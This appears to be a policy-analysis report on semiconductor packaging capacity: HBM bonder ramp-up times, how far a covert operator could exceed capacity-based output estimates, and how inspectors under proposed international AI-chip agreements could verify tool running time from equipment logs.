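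Even machines that a firm can add a few at a time take a while to arrive. In April, ASE raised its machinery budget by $0.6 billion, mostly for testing dies before packaging. It planned to install these machines in the fourth quarter and use them to raise output in 2027.

A line that uses an untried process takes even longer. ASE had already installed an automated pilot line for packaging on large rectangular panels instead of round wafers, but customers still had to qualify it, and ASE didn't expect even small-volume production before 2027, at least eight months later.

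### AP8 and AP7: plans and events

AP8, a TSMC advanced packaging plant in southern Taiwan, is a former display factory that TSMC agreed to buy from the panel maker Innolux in August 2024. TrendForce's *TSMC’s Newly Acquired AP8 Facility in Southern Taiwan Rumored to Start Production* (2024) relayed a report that TSMC bought it mainly to avoid the lengthy environmental assessment that a new site would need. The building needed only internal changes. Suppliers were to begin delivering equipment in April 2025, trial production might take another quarter, and production would start in the second half of 2025.

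Under that plan, TSMC would have had its first machines about eight months after the purchase and begun production after 11 to 16 months. In March 2025, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Speeds Up AP7 and AP8 Build-Outs, Targets Doubling SoIC Capacity* described AP8 as ahead of schedule, but its dates had not changed since September.

Both reports came out before the planned move-in, so they show only what TSMC intended. Some indirect evidence suggests that its expansion as a whole was on time. In September 2024, analysts projected CoWoS capacity of about 70,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, which is the midpoint of Epoch AI's later estimate for that date. The match doesn't show how much of that capacity was at AP8 or how much was already making product.

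AP7, in Chiayi, is a new site with several phases, and its history shows how plans can change:

- In March 2025, TSMC reportedly planned to start installing equipment that August instead of at the end of the year. The priority was SoIC, a process that stacks chips directly on top of one another.
- In December 2025, TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds Advanced Packaging* (2025) reported that Phase 2 had recently begun installing and testing equipment, with production due in 2026. Move-in had therefore started in the second half of 2025, but perhaps a few months after August.
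- Builders had found archaeological remains at the Phase 1 site, so Phase 2 overtook it. Phase 1, which will concentrate on SoIC, was due to receive its equipment in 2026 and start mass production in 2027. These dates were unchanged in January 2026.

Phase 2 will initially package iPhone processors. An estimate of AI chip output for 2026 that included the machines being installed at AP7 in late 2025 would have been wrong about both the product and the date.

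### TSMC's three-quarter target

He also said that TSMC could no longer expand packaging step by step. In some cases it now has to complete an expansion within a year, or even reach peak capacity within three quarters. These are targets for part of TSMC's capacity, not measured averages. He gave them while explaining why the company needs equipment suppliers close by.

It is also unclear whether the three quarters begin when the machines arrive or when the line makes its first product. The difference matters if installation and trials take three months and output then climbs steadily. If the three quarters begin with the first product, the ramp takes nine months, and the line produces the equivalent of 4.5 months of full output in the year after delivery. If they begin when the machines arrive, the ramp takes six months, and the line produces the equivalent of 6 months of full output in that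 year.

"Peak capacity" might also mean only that every machine is installed and running. A line can reach that point before it produces its planned output of good packages, because its yield may still be poor.

### HBM lines

SK hynix's switch to HBM4 is the best-documented recent start-up of HBM production. The Asia Business Daily reported in January 2026 that the company had set up a mass-production system by September 2025, was already selling Nvidia large numbers of samples, and expected full-scale production early in 2026.

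In June, TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places 44.2bn Won TC Bonder Order with Hanmi* (2026) reported Nvidia's chief executive as saying that all three big memory makers had passed HBM4 qualification tests and were moving into mass production. The statement came nine months after SK hynix's production system was ready, though the company may have passed the tests well before June. In the meantime, its machines were making samples that Nvidia paid for.

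The statement also sets a latest date for Samsung and Micron, but it doesn't show when their packaging lines started or reached full output. Hanmi has announced bonder sales to Micron, including a 22.6 billion won order reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Signs TC Bonder Contract for HBM with US Micron*, but a contract alone doesn't establish those dates for the line that received the machines.

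SK hynix's orders in 2025 show how much arrival dates matter. The company bought bonders worth 55.2 billion won from Hanmi and 80.5 billion won from Hanwha, according to The Asia Business Daily. At about 3 billion won each, that would be roughly 45 machines, although Hanwha's price may differ. Nearly all the orders came in January, March and May.

Suppose each machine arrived three months after its order and needed another month for installation and qualification. By the end of the year, the 45 bonders would have had about 200 machine-months available for production. An inspector who counted them in December and assumed they had worked since January would calculate 540 machine-months, about 2.7 times the actual figure.

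New bonders also need memory dies. TrendForce reports that SK hynix's M15X plant in Cheongju was due to open in the second half of 2026 at 40,000 DRAM wafers a month and rise to about 80,000 in 2027. The bonders ordered in June were for the company's packaging plant in the same city. If the wafer plant ramps up more slowly than the packaging plant, it will limit the packaging plant's output.

Comparable dates for orders, deliveries or qualification don't appear to be public for CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. An estimate for its HBM lines has to use durations from Korea and Taiwan, which may be too short if CXMT relies on new equipment suppliers. Hanwha had made other chip-placement machines for decades when it started developing its bonder in 2020, but it first supplied SK hynix in 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily. It won its first order only after the bonder passed SK hynix's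 final quality test. Once a plant has approved a model, further orders can follow quickly. Hanwha's second order came 13 days after its first.

### Adding machines, converting a line or building a plant

| Type of expansion | From order or purchase to first output | Ramp to full output |
|---|---|---|
| More bonders on a working line | 4 to 6 months | 1 to 3 months |
| New line in an existing building | 9 to 16 months | 6 to 9 months |
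| New site | 2 to 5 years | 6 to 12 months |

Adding bonders is fastest because the plant already has power, clean air, trained staff and a working recipe. Engineers can copy the settings from a neighboring bonder and compare the results. The new bonders raise output only if the other steps have spare capacity.

Using an existing building saves construction time, but the building may not be ready for use. In spring 2026, ASE announced that it was buying two buildings for LEAP. On its April call, it said the occupants would have to leave before it could install machines, and contractors would have to fit wiring and other services. It expected to begin raising output in early 2027, nine months to a year after the purchases.

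Converting a packaging line from one product to another should take less time than fitting out an empty building, because some of the machines can stay. The plant still has to install the machines it lacks and qualify the new process. It also loses the old product's output during the work, so a conversion adds less to total packaging output than the same capacity in a new building. TSMC converted an InFO line at Longtan for CoWoS, but there is no public record of how long that took.

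A new site takes longest. In 2024, TSMC's Jun He said the company was cutting the time to build a plant from the usual three to five years to under two, according to TrendForce. In Arizona, TSMC was expected to put packaging on land it had reserved for another phase of its existing campus, because a separate site would take too long, TrendForce reported. Even so, equipment installation would begin only around the end of 2027.

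A packaging plant may also have to wait for its suppliers to expand. Samsung Electro-Mechanics' new substrate line will take two years from the start of investment to production, even at an existing site. A packaging firm that ordered bonders in late 2026 and relied on those substrates would receive its machines long before it could use them fully.

### Learning during the ramp

A new line makes less than planned partly because engineers don't yet understand its faults. In HBM, even a small improvement in the success rate at each bond, from 97% to 99%, gives a plant 28% more good twelve-layer stacks from the same bonding hours, according to Patel and colleagues' rule.

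Engineers need machine time to find the faults. *Learning and Process Improvement During Production Ramp-Up* (Christian Terwiesch and Roger Bohn, 2001) models a plant that learns by running experiments, which use capacity that could have made product. Experiments are most expensive early in the ramp, when a new product sells for the highest price, but early learning is also the most valuable because it improves everything the plant makes afterwards.

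Suppose a line can bond 1,000 twelve-layer stacks a day, and each bond succeeds 97% of the time. If the line only makes product and the success rate never improves, it produces 694 good stacks a day. Suppose instead that engineers use a fifth of the capacity for experiments for 90 days and then raise the success rate to 99%.

- During the experiments, the line makes 555 good stacks a day and falls behind by about 12,500 in total.
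- Afterwards, it makes 886 a day, which is 193 more than before.
- It makes up the lost stacks in 65 days and is ahead from then on.

A plant that runs the experiments therefore takes about five months to catch up in total output with one that skips them. Skipping them would help a plant ship more of an urgent order due in three months, but would lose it a lot of output if it ran for years.

Terwiesch and Bohn also examined what happens when running a line faster causes more defects. Rushing the ramp can then reduce usable output. If the line in the example had reached a 99% success rate at each bond, and running 10% faster lowered that rate to 98%, it would make 863 good stacks a day instead of 886.

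Running time is therefore a poor measure of progress on a new line. Suppose its bonders run for 90% of their planned hours, a fifth of that time goes to experiments, and each bond still has a 97% chance of success. The line would then make only 56% as many good stacks as it will when mature.

A second line with the same machines and product should start faster than the first because engineers can reuse much of what they learned, although new staff and a different building can bring new problems. ASE's Tien Wu told investors in July 2026 that the company would develop an efficient automated line in Taiwan before moving the process to other countries.

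### How much output a start-up costs

Three numbers are enough for a simple estimate. Let L be the delay in months before the first output, R the length of the ramp in months, and C the full monthly output of good product. If output climbs in a straight line during the ramp, its average over those months is half of C, so the ramp costs R/2 months of full output. Once the ramp is over, cumulative output by month T is:

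C × (T − L − R/2)

During the ramp, output is (T − L)/R of its full level, and cumulative output is C × (T − L)² ÷ (2R).

The delay L should cover only the time after the date from which T is counted. If T counts from the day the bonders arrive, L should include installation and qualification but not the supplier's delivery time. A three-month delay and a nine-month ramp would fit the trial quarter planned for AP8, followed by a ramp at TSMC's target pace measured from the first product. A one-month delay and a six-month ramp would fit a faster start at a plant whose staff know the process. The table gives cumulative output in months of full production.

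| Months since delivery | L = 3, R = 9 | L = 1, R = 6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 12 | 4.5 | 8 | 1.78 |
| 24 | 16.5 | 20 | 1.21 |
| 36 | 28.5 | 32 | 1.12 |
| 60 | 52.5 | 56 | 1.07 |

The faster line's lead never exceeds 3.5 months of full output. That is a large share of what either line makes in its first year, but a small share of what it makes over five years. Uncertainty about start-up time can therefore make an estimate of this year's chip output badly wrong and still leave a good estimate of the total over several years.

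The ramp factor in the estimating formula is cumulative output divided by C × T. For the first year, it is 0.375 for the slower line and 0.67 for the faster one. These values already include early yield losses and experiments.

Output rarely rises in a straight line during a ramp. It may stay low for months while engineers look for a fault, then jump when they fix it. If the slower line averaged 35% of full output during its ramp instead of 50%, it would make the equivalent of 3.2 months of full output in the first year, compared with 5.9 months if it averaged 65%. The shape of the ramp changes the first-year estimate by 30% in either direction, but the three-year estimate by only about 5%.

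These ratios shrink with time only if the plant buys its machines all at once, because a plant that keeps expanding always has some machines in start-up. Suppose its number of bonders doubles every year, a little faster than Epoch AI's estimates imply for TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025. If each new machine has a three-month delay and then a nine-month ramp, the plant's output at any moment is about 66% of what its installed bonders could make when mature. With a one-month delay and a six-month ramp, it is about 80%. The second output is 1.22 times the first, and that ratio stays constant as long as the expansion continues at this pace.

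A forecast for a growing plant should list bonders by arrival date and apply the delay and ramp to each batch. If only the total number of bonders is known, a delay of three months and a ramp of nine is a reasonable starting point for a new kind of line. For bonders added to a mature line, a delay of one to two months and a ramp of one to three fits better, which gives the equivalent of 8.5 to 10.5 months of full output in the year after delivery. An inspector calculating a ceiling on output should use the shortest delay and ramp in the range, unless records show that the machines started later.

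## How far could a covert operator exceed a capacity-based estimate?

The operator of a mature packaging line could exceed a careful estimate by about 16% by running the machines harder. If the estimator assumed that the machines process product only 60% of the time, the operator could exceed the estimate by 57%. A new line can exceed an estimate by more than this in its first year, mainly because start-up times vary widely. Many covert operators would fall well short of these limits because of trouble getting repairs, staff and memory.

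### The limit on extra running time

If an estimate has the right tool count, throughput, yield and ramp factor, it can be wrong only about the productive share. In that case:

excess factor = actual productive share ÷ assumed productive share

No machine can process product for more than 100% of the calendar, so the excess factor can't be higher than 1 divided by the share of the calendar that the estimator assumes. If that share is 60%, the limit is 1.67.

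Bonders have to stop for maintenance and sometimes wait for work. The first example of 100 bonders used an illustrative ceiling of 90%, but the evidence on downtime and standby supports a range. At best, a bonder loses 5% of calendar time to maintenance and faults, and a large plant loses 1% of the remaining time to waiting, which leaves 94% productive. A line driven hard but with more typical losses of 10% and 5% would reach 85.5%.

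| Assumed share | Actual share 85.5% | 90% | 94% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.57 | 1.67 |
| 65% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.45 | 1.54 |
| 81% | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.23 |
| 85% | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.18 |

The 81% row represents a busy commercial line, which loses 10% of calendar time to downtime and 10% of the rest to standby. The excess factor depends more on the share the estimator assumes than on how hard the operator runs the line. Raising the actual share from 85.5% to 94% increases the factor by a tenth, while lowering the assumed share from 81% to 60% increases it by more than a third.

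### Where extra output could come from

| Source | Largest plausible gain | How long it lasts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing weekends as well as weekdays | 1.3 to 1.4, or almost nothing if the line already runs continuously | Indefinitely | Another crew, with night and weekend pay |
| Keeping machines supplied with work | 1.06 if they were busy 90% of the time, 1.58 if 60% | As long as material lasts | Larger stocks and later deliveries |
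| Fewer changeovers and trials | 1.10 from changeovers and 1.17 from trials, at a plant with many products | Until the operator needs a new product | Slower development |
| Postponing maintenance | 1.04 | A few weeks | Breakdowns and scrap |
| Bonding faster | About 1.1 | Indefinitely, if yield holds | Failed joints and wasted dies |
| Accepting weaker product | 1.04 on a mature line, 1.15 on a poor one | As long as users tolerate it | Slower or less reliable accelerators |

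Additional shifts might be slightly less productive than the existing ones. *Estimates of Emergency Operating Capacity in U.S. Manufacturing and Nonmanufacturing Industries* (Belzer, Serot and Kellogg, 1991), written for US emergency planners, reviewed research on night work and found little that measured industrial output. In one cited study of women making electronic equipment in Yugoslavia, productivity was 102.1% on the afternoon shift and 97.2% on the night shift.

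Belzer and colleagues settled on a 5% loss for hours beyond 110 a week. For a line that goes from 120 running hours a week to 160, this is equivalent to losing two of the 40 added hours, so output rises by 32% instead of 33%. The effect on a bonder may be smaller still, because its speed doesn't depend on the operator. Tired operators would reduce output mainly by taking longer to clear jams.

The figures for changeovers and trials come from Suraphan's Thai plant. An HBM line has fewer changeovers to remove but may run many trials, because each generation of memory needs a new process.

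Postponing maintenance adds very little output over a year. If a plant skipped all planned maintenance for eight weeks before a deadline and nothing broke, it would produce 3.7% more in those weeks, or 0.6% of a year's output.

### Why faster bonding can spoil more stacks

Once the solder has melted, the bond head holds the die still while the solder spreads over the contacts, then cools it until the joints are solid. Heating and cooling took up 71% of the cycle in Kulicke & Soffa's film process, so an operator trying to speed up production would have to shorten them.

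Faster heating makes the temperature less even across the die, so some of the solder may not melt and the die may warp. If the hold is too short, the solder may not cover the whole contact. In a process that uses film, the film also needs time to flow into the gap between the dies, and it can trap air if that time is too short. The die can shift if the head releases it before the solder has set.

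Eitan warns that even tiny variations in warpage, residue or the gap between dies can add up to large yield losses as stacks grow taller. Eitan's employer, ASMPT, has an interest in stressing this problem because it sells a process meant to reduce such variation, but the arithmetic supports the warning.

HBM makers keep their yield data private, so an outsider can't say how many joints fail at each speed. It is possible to calculate how many additional failures would cancel the gain. If each bond succeeds with probability p and a stack needs n bonds, then by Patel and colleagues' simple rule:

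good stacks per hour = bonds per hour × pⁿ ÷ n

Suppose p is 99% at normal speed. The table shows the success rate at which faster bonding stops producing more good stacks.

| Speed increase | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| 25% | 96.3% | 97.2% | 97.6% |

A 10% increase in speed produces no more working twelve-layer stacks if the failure rate at each bond rises from 1% to 1.8%. With sixteen layers, the most that the HBM4 standard allows, a rise to 1.6% cancels the gain.

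Even at break-even, the faster line uses 10% more dies to make the same number of good stacks. With enough dies for a million twelve-layer stacks, a plant would make about 886,000 good ones at a 99% success rate and 804,000 at 98.2%. An operator short of memory dies might therefore do better to bond more slowly.

Some gains in speed don't reduce yield. Kulicke & Soffa raised output 40% by picking up dies while the bond head was still warm, and Eitan expects new heaters to speed up heating and cooling on ASMPT's bonders. An inspector who used the old rated throughput for an upgraded machine would underestimate its output even with the right running time, so inspectors should update the rating whenever a plant upgrades its machines or process.

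For a mature process on unchanged machines, 10% is a reasonable allowance for extra speed over a year. This figure is a judgment. Commercial firms already have good reason to bond as fast as their yield permits, so a covert operator could probably go only a little faster.

### Using stacks that a customer would reject

HBM makers reject some working stacks because they are too slow, run too hot or seem likely to fail early. A government might accept them. At a 99% success rate for each bond, about 89% of twelve-layer stacks are good. If a third of the rejects were usable (an illustrative figure), the supply of stacks would rise by 4%.

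At a 97% success rate, only 69% of stacks are good, and using a third of the rejects would raise supply by 15%. The poor line gains more from using rejects than the good line does, but it still makes fewer usable stacks than the good line makes without using any.

Shortening the tests could also raise shipments if testers were the bottleneck, but more faulty stacks would reach the accelerator line. If 1% of the stacks reaching it were faulty, about 8% of accelerators with eight stacks would contain at least one bad stack, and each of those accelerators might waste a processor and up to seven good stacks.

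### Gains that overlap

Multiplying the separate gains can give an impossible result. Suppose an estimator assumes a productive share of 60%, and an analyst credits the operator with factors of 1.4 for weekend shifts, 1.19 for less standby, 1.10 for fewer changeovers and 1.04 for skipped maintenance. The product is 1.91, which would require each bonder to work 114% of calendar hours. All four gains draw on the same idle hours, and together they can't raise the share above about 94%, which gives an excess factor of 1.57.

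Other gains work against each other:

- Stopping trials also stops the experiments that could lead to a faster process or a better yield.
- Faster bonding puts each bond head through more heating cycles a week, so it needs more upkeep just as the operator is trying to postpone maintenance.
- Some of the weak stacks that an operator might accept would be the result of rushing, so the analyst shouldn't count a full gain from both.

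An operator can combine more running time with faster bonding if it has enough dies and the other steps on the line can keep up. A line that runs 94% of the time instead of the assumed 81% would produce 1.16 times the estimated output. Bonding 10% faster at the same yield would raise that to 1.28 times.

### Emergency estimates from American plants

The US government has long asked factory managers how much they could produce in a national emergency. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Survey of Plant Capacity* (2005) compares actual output with two measures of capacity. Full production is the most a plant could make under normal and realistic conditions with the machines it has ready. National emergency production is the most it could sustain for a year or longer while running as close to 168 hours a week as possible, with minimal downtime.

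The table gives the results for the fourth quarter of each year. The last two columns follow from the published percentages.

| | Actual output as share of full | Actual output as share of emergency | Emergency ÷ full | Emergency ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors, 2002 | 65% | 56% | 1.16 | 1.79 |
| Semiconductors, 2003 | 79% | 74% | 1.07 | 1.35 |
| Semiconductors, 2004 | 83% | 79% | 1.05 | 1.27 |
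| All manufacturing, 2004 | 70% | 51% | 1.37 | 1.96 |

Chip makers thought that in an emergency they could produce only 5% to 16% more than their normal full output. For manufacturing as a whole the figure was 37%, probably because many other factories close at night or at weekends. Chip makers could have raised their actual output by 79% in 2002, but most of that increase would have come from using capacity that weak demand had left idle.

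The gap of 5% to 16% is close to what the estimates for bonders imply. A busy commercial line at 81% could produce 6% more by reaching 85.5%, or 16% more by reaching 94%. The agreement is encouraging, but the survey covers semiconductor plants in general and is more than 20 years old. The Bureau's figures for 2000 and 2001 imply larger gaps (26% and 39%), though it filled in more than half of the underlying data for those years.

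The emergency figures may also overstate running time. Managers could count machines that needed extensive reconditioning, and could assume a different product mix, more work sent to outside firms, and full availability of labor and materials. They answered in dollars, so a switch to more expensive products could raise the total without extra machine hours.

The survey now includes the emergency question. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, the question disappeared when the Defense Department stopped funding the survey in 2007, and the department showed renewed interest in 2009. The Bureau's *Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization FAQs* tells plants with several products to base their full and emergency estimates on the most expensive one, which could inflate both. The results now combine chips with other electronic components, so the older survey is more useful here.

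Belzer and colleagues calculated emergency capacity differently, multiplying each industry's practical capacity, roughly its full output on a normal schedule, by a "shift factor" that reflected how many more hours its plants could run. The factors ranged from 1.04 to 3.2, and were near 1 for industries that already ran continuously, such as steel and petroleum refining. A packaging line already staffed day and night would also have a factor near 1.

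For most industries, they allowed 8 hours a week for maintenance and other downtime. That is 4.8% of calendar time, almost the same as the 5% lower limit for bonders. They based the allowance partly on a telephone survey of plants in Washington State. Among 18 firms in metals, machinery and similar industries, average estimates of unavoidable downtime were 7 to 9 hours a week, and four firms said nothing would stop them from running continuously. These answers may be optimistic, because the firms did not have to run their machines that way for a year.

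Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Estimates of emergency operating capacity in U.S. manufacturing industries* later extended the work to 458 industries, with projections to 2005. These are also planning figures, not records of actual increases in factory output.

### How much output rises in real booms

Actual increases in utilization have been modest. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026) puts average capacity utilization in US manufacturing at 78.2% for 1972 to 2025. The high in 1994–95 was 84.6%, which is 8% above the average. Manufacturers would need to raise utilization by 12% from its level of 75.7% in the second quarter of 2026 to match that high.

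*Capacity Utilization*, from the St. Louis Fed's economic database FRED, describes the Federal Reserve's measure of capacity as the greatest output a plant can maintain on a realistic work schedule with normal downtime, rather than by running around the clock. Utilization figures therefore show how much of this ordinary capacity a commercial boom fills, and a government could push production further.

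*Can Tariffs Spur Higher Factory Floor Utilization?* (Braun, Decker and Kamal, 2025) compares each industry's utilization in late 2024 with its highest level in the previous ten years. The gap was about 5 percentage points or less in food, petroleum and basic chemicals, where plants tend to run at high utilization, and around 10 points or more in steel and household appliances. Carmakers could have raised output by more than 15% by returning to their average utilization in the 1990s.

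Braun and colleagues also looked at whether new tariffs had led protected industries to use their spare capacity. By August 2025, those industries had not raised utilization more than others, and they were more likely to report weak orders and a shortage of workers. A government that wanted AI chips could guarantee orders but would still have to find workers.

### Losing the makers' engineers

Without the manufacturer's help, a plant could take much longer to repair its bonders. The bonder in the earlier example fails once every 100 running hours. If technicians repair it in 3 hours, it can run for 92% of calendar time. If they need 12 hours because nobody on site recognizes the fault, it can run for 85%. If they need 48 hours because a part has to come through an intermediary, it can run for only 64%.

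The plant could limit the loss by taking parts from some of its own machines. If it stripped 10 of its 100 bonders for parts and this kept repairs on the other 90 down to 3 hours, the line would still have 83% of its total tool-hours available. But this works only if different parts fail on different machines. If every bonder wears out the same type of heater, the spares from ten machines won't last long.

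Hanmi's dispute with SK hynix in 2025 is the closest public example for HBM bonders. Patel and colleagues predicted that the loss of Hanmi's engineers would soon stop SK hynix's main shipments, but SK hynix later placed new orders with Hanmi. The episode still suggests that even the leading HBM maker depended heavily on outside service.

Chinese wafer plants have operated through a longer loss of support. In October 2022, the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents from supporting the most advanced chip production in China without a license. American equipment makers withdrew engineers from Chinese plants, including those of the memory maker YMTC. YMTC kept producing and later brought out new generations of memory, so a plant can stay open without this help. But this doesn't show how many hours YMTC's machines lost, and wafer-processing tools differ from bonders.

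As of 2026, Chinese memory makers have begun to supply HBM, which shows that they can operate a stacking process. But the quantities are too small to show how hard their bonders run, especially since the number of bonders isn't public.

The effect of losing the equipment makers' support would change over time. A plant with a stock of spare parts might run normally for a year, then slow down as the stock ran out. Meanwhile, its technicians would be learning to do the equipment makers' work, and local firms might begin to copy the parts. An estimate for a secret line could therefore need to assume either more or less downtime in its third year than in its first.

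### Staff, secrecy and supplies

These handicaps would affect some covert operators more than others. A declared plant that secretly made more than it reported could keep its equipment makers' engineers, experienced crews and normal suppliers, while a secret plant might have none of them. The difficulties of running a secret plant are therefore no reason for an inspector to lower the ceiling for a declared one.

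Secrecy makes staffing harder because every worker is a potential witness, which gives the operator a reason to hire few. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, including those about chip production. A plant with two crews instead of the usual four would be staffed for only 84 hours a week, half of the total, and would lose more output than it would from most repair problems.

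The operator could ask trusted crews to work longer hours, and a government could offer high pay or compel people to work. Scher and Thiergart assume that well-resourced states would be the main violators. An inspector calculating a ceiling should assume the same, and shouldn't count on a staff shortage to limit output.

Shortages of memory could matter far more. Epoch AI estimates that about 240,000 of Huawei's accelerators in 2026 will use Chinese-made HBM. If each had eight twelve-layer stacks, they would need about 23 million good bonds. One bonder makes about 3.5 million a year if it runs productively 81% of the time at 500 bonds an hour, the bottom of Patel's range. Allowing for 11% scrap, seven or eight bonders could do all the stacking, and thirteen would be enough even if half of the stacks failed.

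Chinese lines may be slower, and their stacks may have fewer layers. But if a country with this much memory had 100 HBM bonders, most of them would be idle. Running them harder would not increase output, and an estimate based on the bonders alone could be more than ten times too high. A large stockpile of memory dies, or a new wafer plant, could remove the limit on memory supply without any new bonders.

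A secret packaging line also needs processor dies, interposers and substrates, and the scarcest input limits the number of finished accelerators. If the operator had processors for 500,000 accelerators and memory for 700,000, the extra memory would sit in storage until more processors arrived.

### Three cases for 100 bonders

The cases below apply to a line with enough memory to keep its bonders at least fairly busy. The percentages are judgments based on the ranges for downtime and standby.

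- In the low case, a secret line has slow repairs and uneven supplies.
- In the central case, an operator drives a well-supplied line hard but gets little help from the bonders' maker.
- In the high case, the line has good support and plenty of material, and almost nothing goes wrong.

For a new line, the cases also differ in start-up time. The delay runs from delivery of the bonders to first output.

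| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time fit to work | 75% | 85% | 95% |
| Share of that time spent working | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| Productive share | 60% | 81% | 94% |
| Productive tool-hours a year in steady running | 526,000 | 707,000 | 823,000 |
| Delay, then ramp | 6 months, then 12 | 3 months, then 9 | 1 month, then 6 |
| First-year output, in equivalent mature tool-hours | 66,000 | 265,000 | 549,000 |

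In the central case, the operator's line is productive for about the same share of the time as a busy commercial line. Steadier work halves standby time, but slower repairs lose about as much time as this saves.

The next table compares each case with two estimates, based on assumed productive shares of 60% and 81%. For the first year, both estimates also include a three-month delay and a nine-month ramp.

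| Excess factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady running, 60% assumed | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.57 |
| Steady running, 81% assumed | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| First year, 60% assumed | 0.33 | 1.35 | 2.79 |
| First year, 81% assumed | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.06 |

Start-up time causes most of the error in the first year. In the high case, the quicker start multiplies output by 1.78, while running the machines for 94% of the time instead of 81% multiplies it by 1.16. The advantage of a quick start fades as the line matures, so the factor by which output exceeds the 81% estimate falls from 2.06 to 1.30 over the first three years.

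A mature line that begins to run harder doesn't have to ramp up again, so the steady-running figures apply from the start if it already has enough crews. In the high case, going from 81% to 94% adds about 114,000 productive tool-hours a year, as much as 16 more bonders would provide at the commercial rate. The operator would also need 16% more dies and enough testing capacity to turn those hours into finished stacks.

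An inspector who wants to account for extra running time on a declared line can set the utilization ceiling at 94%. To allow for faster bonding as well, the inspector can raise the rated throughput by 10%. Together, these assumptions give a maximum output 1.28 times that of a busy commercial line with the same bonders. For a new line, the inspector should also assume a one-month delay and a six-month ramp unless there is evidence of a later start.

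## How could inspectors tell how hard the tools are being run?

Inspectors need to assume a ceiling on running time, such as 94%, only when they don't know the true figure. Many factory tools can record their own running time, so at a plant that admits inspectors, they could use measurements instead. At other plants, most outside signs are too weak to distinguish a busy commercial line from one running at its limit.

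### What the proposed agreements would allow

Under Article VI of the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of the factories that make logic chips and HBM, and of testing, packaging and assembly. Production would halt wherever monitoring wasn't feasible. An executive council, initially the United States and China, could also limit how many AI chips the parties make each year. The limit would allow for replacements and modest growth but prevent parties from building up capacity they could exploit after leaving the agreement.

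Article VI therefore covers packaging lines, but it does not address how hard their tools run, and it leaves the monitoring methods to a future annex. One precedent it cites is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving a factory if they were large enough to carry a missile. Memory stacks would be much harder to detect at a factory gate. If 100 bonders ran productively 94% of the time instead of 81%, the extra 114,000 tool-hours a year could yield about 4.2 million good twelve-layer stacks at 500 bonds an hour. Each stack is about a centimetre square and less than a millimetre thick, so the whole year's extra output would fit in half a cubic metre if packed without trays.

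Scher and Thiergart suggest using inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to check that chip factories have the capacity they claim and make nothing unauthorized. They rate these methods as highly feasible within a year. Their entry on factory inspections doesn't mention packaging lines or utilization either. Counting and timing the tools would confirm a plant's capacity, but an inspector would still have to find out how much of it the plant had used.

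In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest using a factory's floor area or its number of lithography machines to estimate its maximum output. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) relies more on records. Chipmakers would log every batch of wafers, and inspectors would compare a central registry with factory output logs, shipping documents and the purchases of large cloud companies. The proposal also calls for registering equipment for making HBM and CoWoS packages.

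Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Two include production caps and three include factory inspections, but none includes both. The two with caps rely on tracking new chips, which misses any chip that never enters the tracking system. Checking how long the tools run could help inspectors detect those chips.

### How a tool records its own time

SEMI (1997) published E58, a now-inactive standard for tools that record their own changes between the six E10 states. A tool can't detect everything E10 requires, such as whether it is idle because material is late or because the plant has no night shift.

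A later standard, E116, requires less of the tool. According to SEMI, a tool that follows E116 reports each change of state, the time spent in each state and the reason for any blockage, both for the whole tool and for its major modules, without input from an operator. *E116 Process State Model*, a page from the factory software supplier Critical Manufacturing, lists the states as Busy, Idle and Blocked. The company's software treats these as productive time, standby and unscheduled downtime, respectively.

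How a plant classifies lost time doesn't affect the productive share. But an inspector has to know whether the Busy hours made product, and that requires the plant's production records as well as the tool's log.

Suppose a bonder's log for one week has 140 hours marked Busy, 14 Idle and 8 Blocked, with no record for the other 6. According to the production records, 8 of the Busy hours were spent on process trials.

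- If the records are accurate and the bonder was off during the gap, its productive share is 132 ÷ 168, or 79%.
- If the "trials" made stacks for use, the share is 83%.
- If the bonder also worked through the gap, the share is 87%.

Even with these doubts, a range of 79% to 87% is much narrower than the 60% to 94% that an outsider might have to consider.

Running hours don't show whether a tool is bonding faster, so the inspector also needs the number of bonds. Records of changes to the tool's settings are useful too. Under GEM, a common standard for connecting tools to a factory's computers, a tool sends a notice when an operator edits its recipe (its stored settings), so shortening the heating step would normally leave a record.

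Packaging plants may not have such logs ready. In a webinar on standards for these plants, SEMI (2024) described more manual work than in wafer plants, small automation budgets and suppliers unfamiliar with its standards. Packaging plants are still adopting the GEM interface, which all equipment for 300 mm wafers has. 3D InCites (2020) reported plans to update E116 for packaging. According to Liu's *New China Advanced Backend Factory Integration Standards Activity*, some packaging factories in China have begun to use a fuller set of standards called GEM 300, but most of their tools lack a standard loading port. There seems to be no public information on how many HBM bonders report E116 states, so an agreement might have to require such reporting.

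### What makes a log believable

An operator hiding output could make the log record too few productive hours by editing the records, disconnecting a bonder, labeling production as trials or leaving some machines out. SEMI designed E116 to avoid late or mistaken entries by staff, not to prevent deliberate forgery.

The easiest check is whether the logs are complete. Every bonder on the inspector's list should have a log, and the hours in each week should add up to 168. The inspector can treat any gap as possible production. Timestamps from different machines are comparable only if the machines' clocks agree, as 3D InCites explains. If a tester's log has a stack arriving before the bonder finished it, either a clock is wrong or someone has changed a record.

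A live copy would prevent the operator from rewriting the log later. SEMI notes that a GEM interface can serve more than one computer, and that a separate data-collection standard gives each user a channel that can't control the tool. An inspector's computer could use one without being able to interfere with production.

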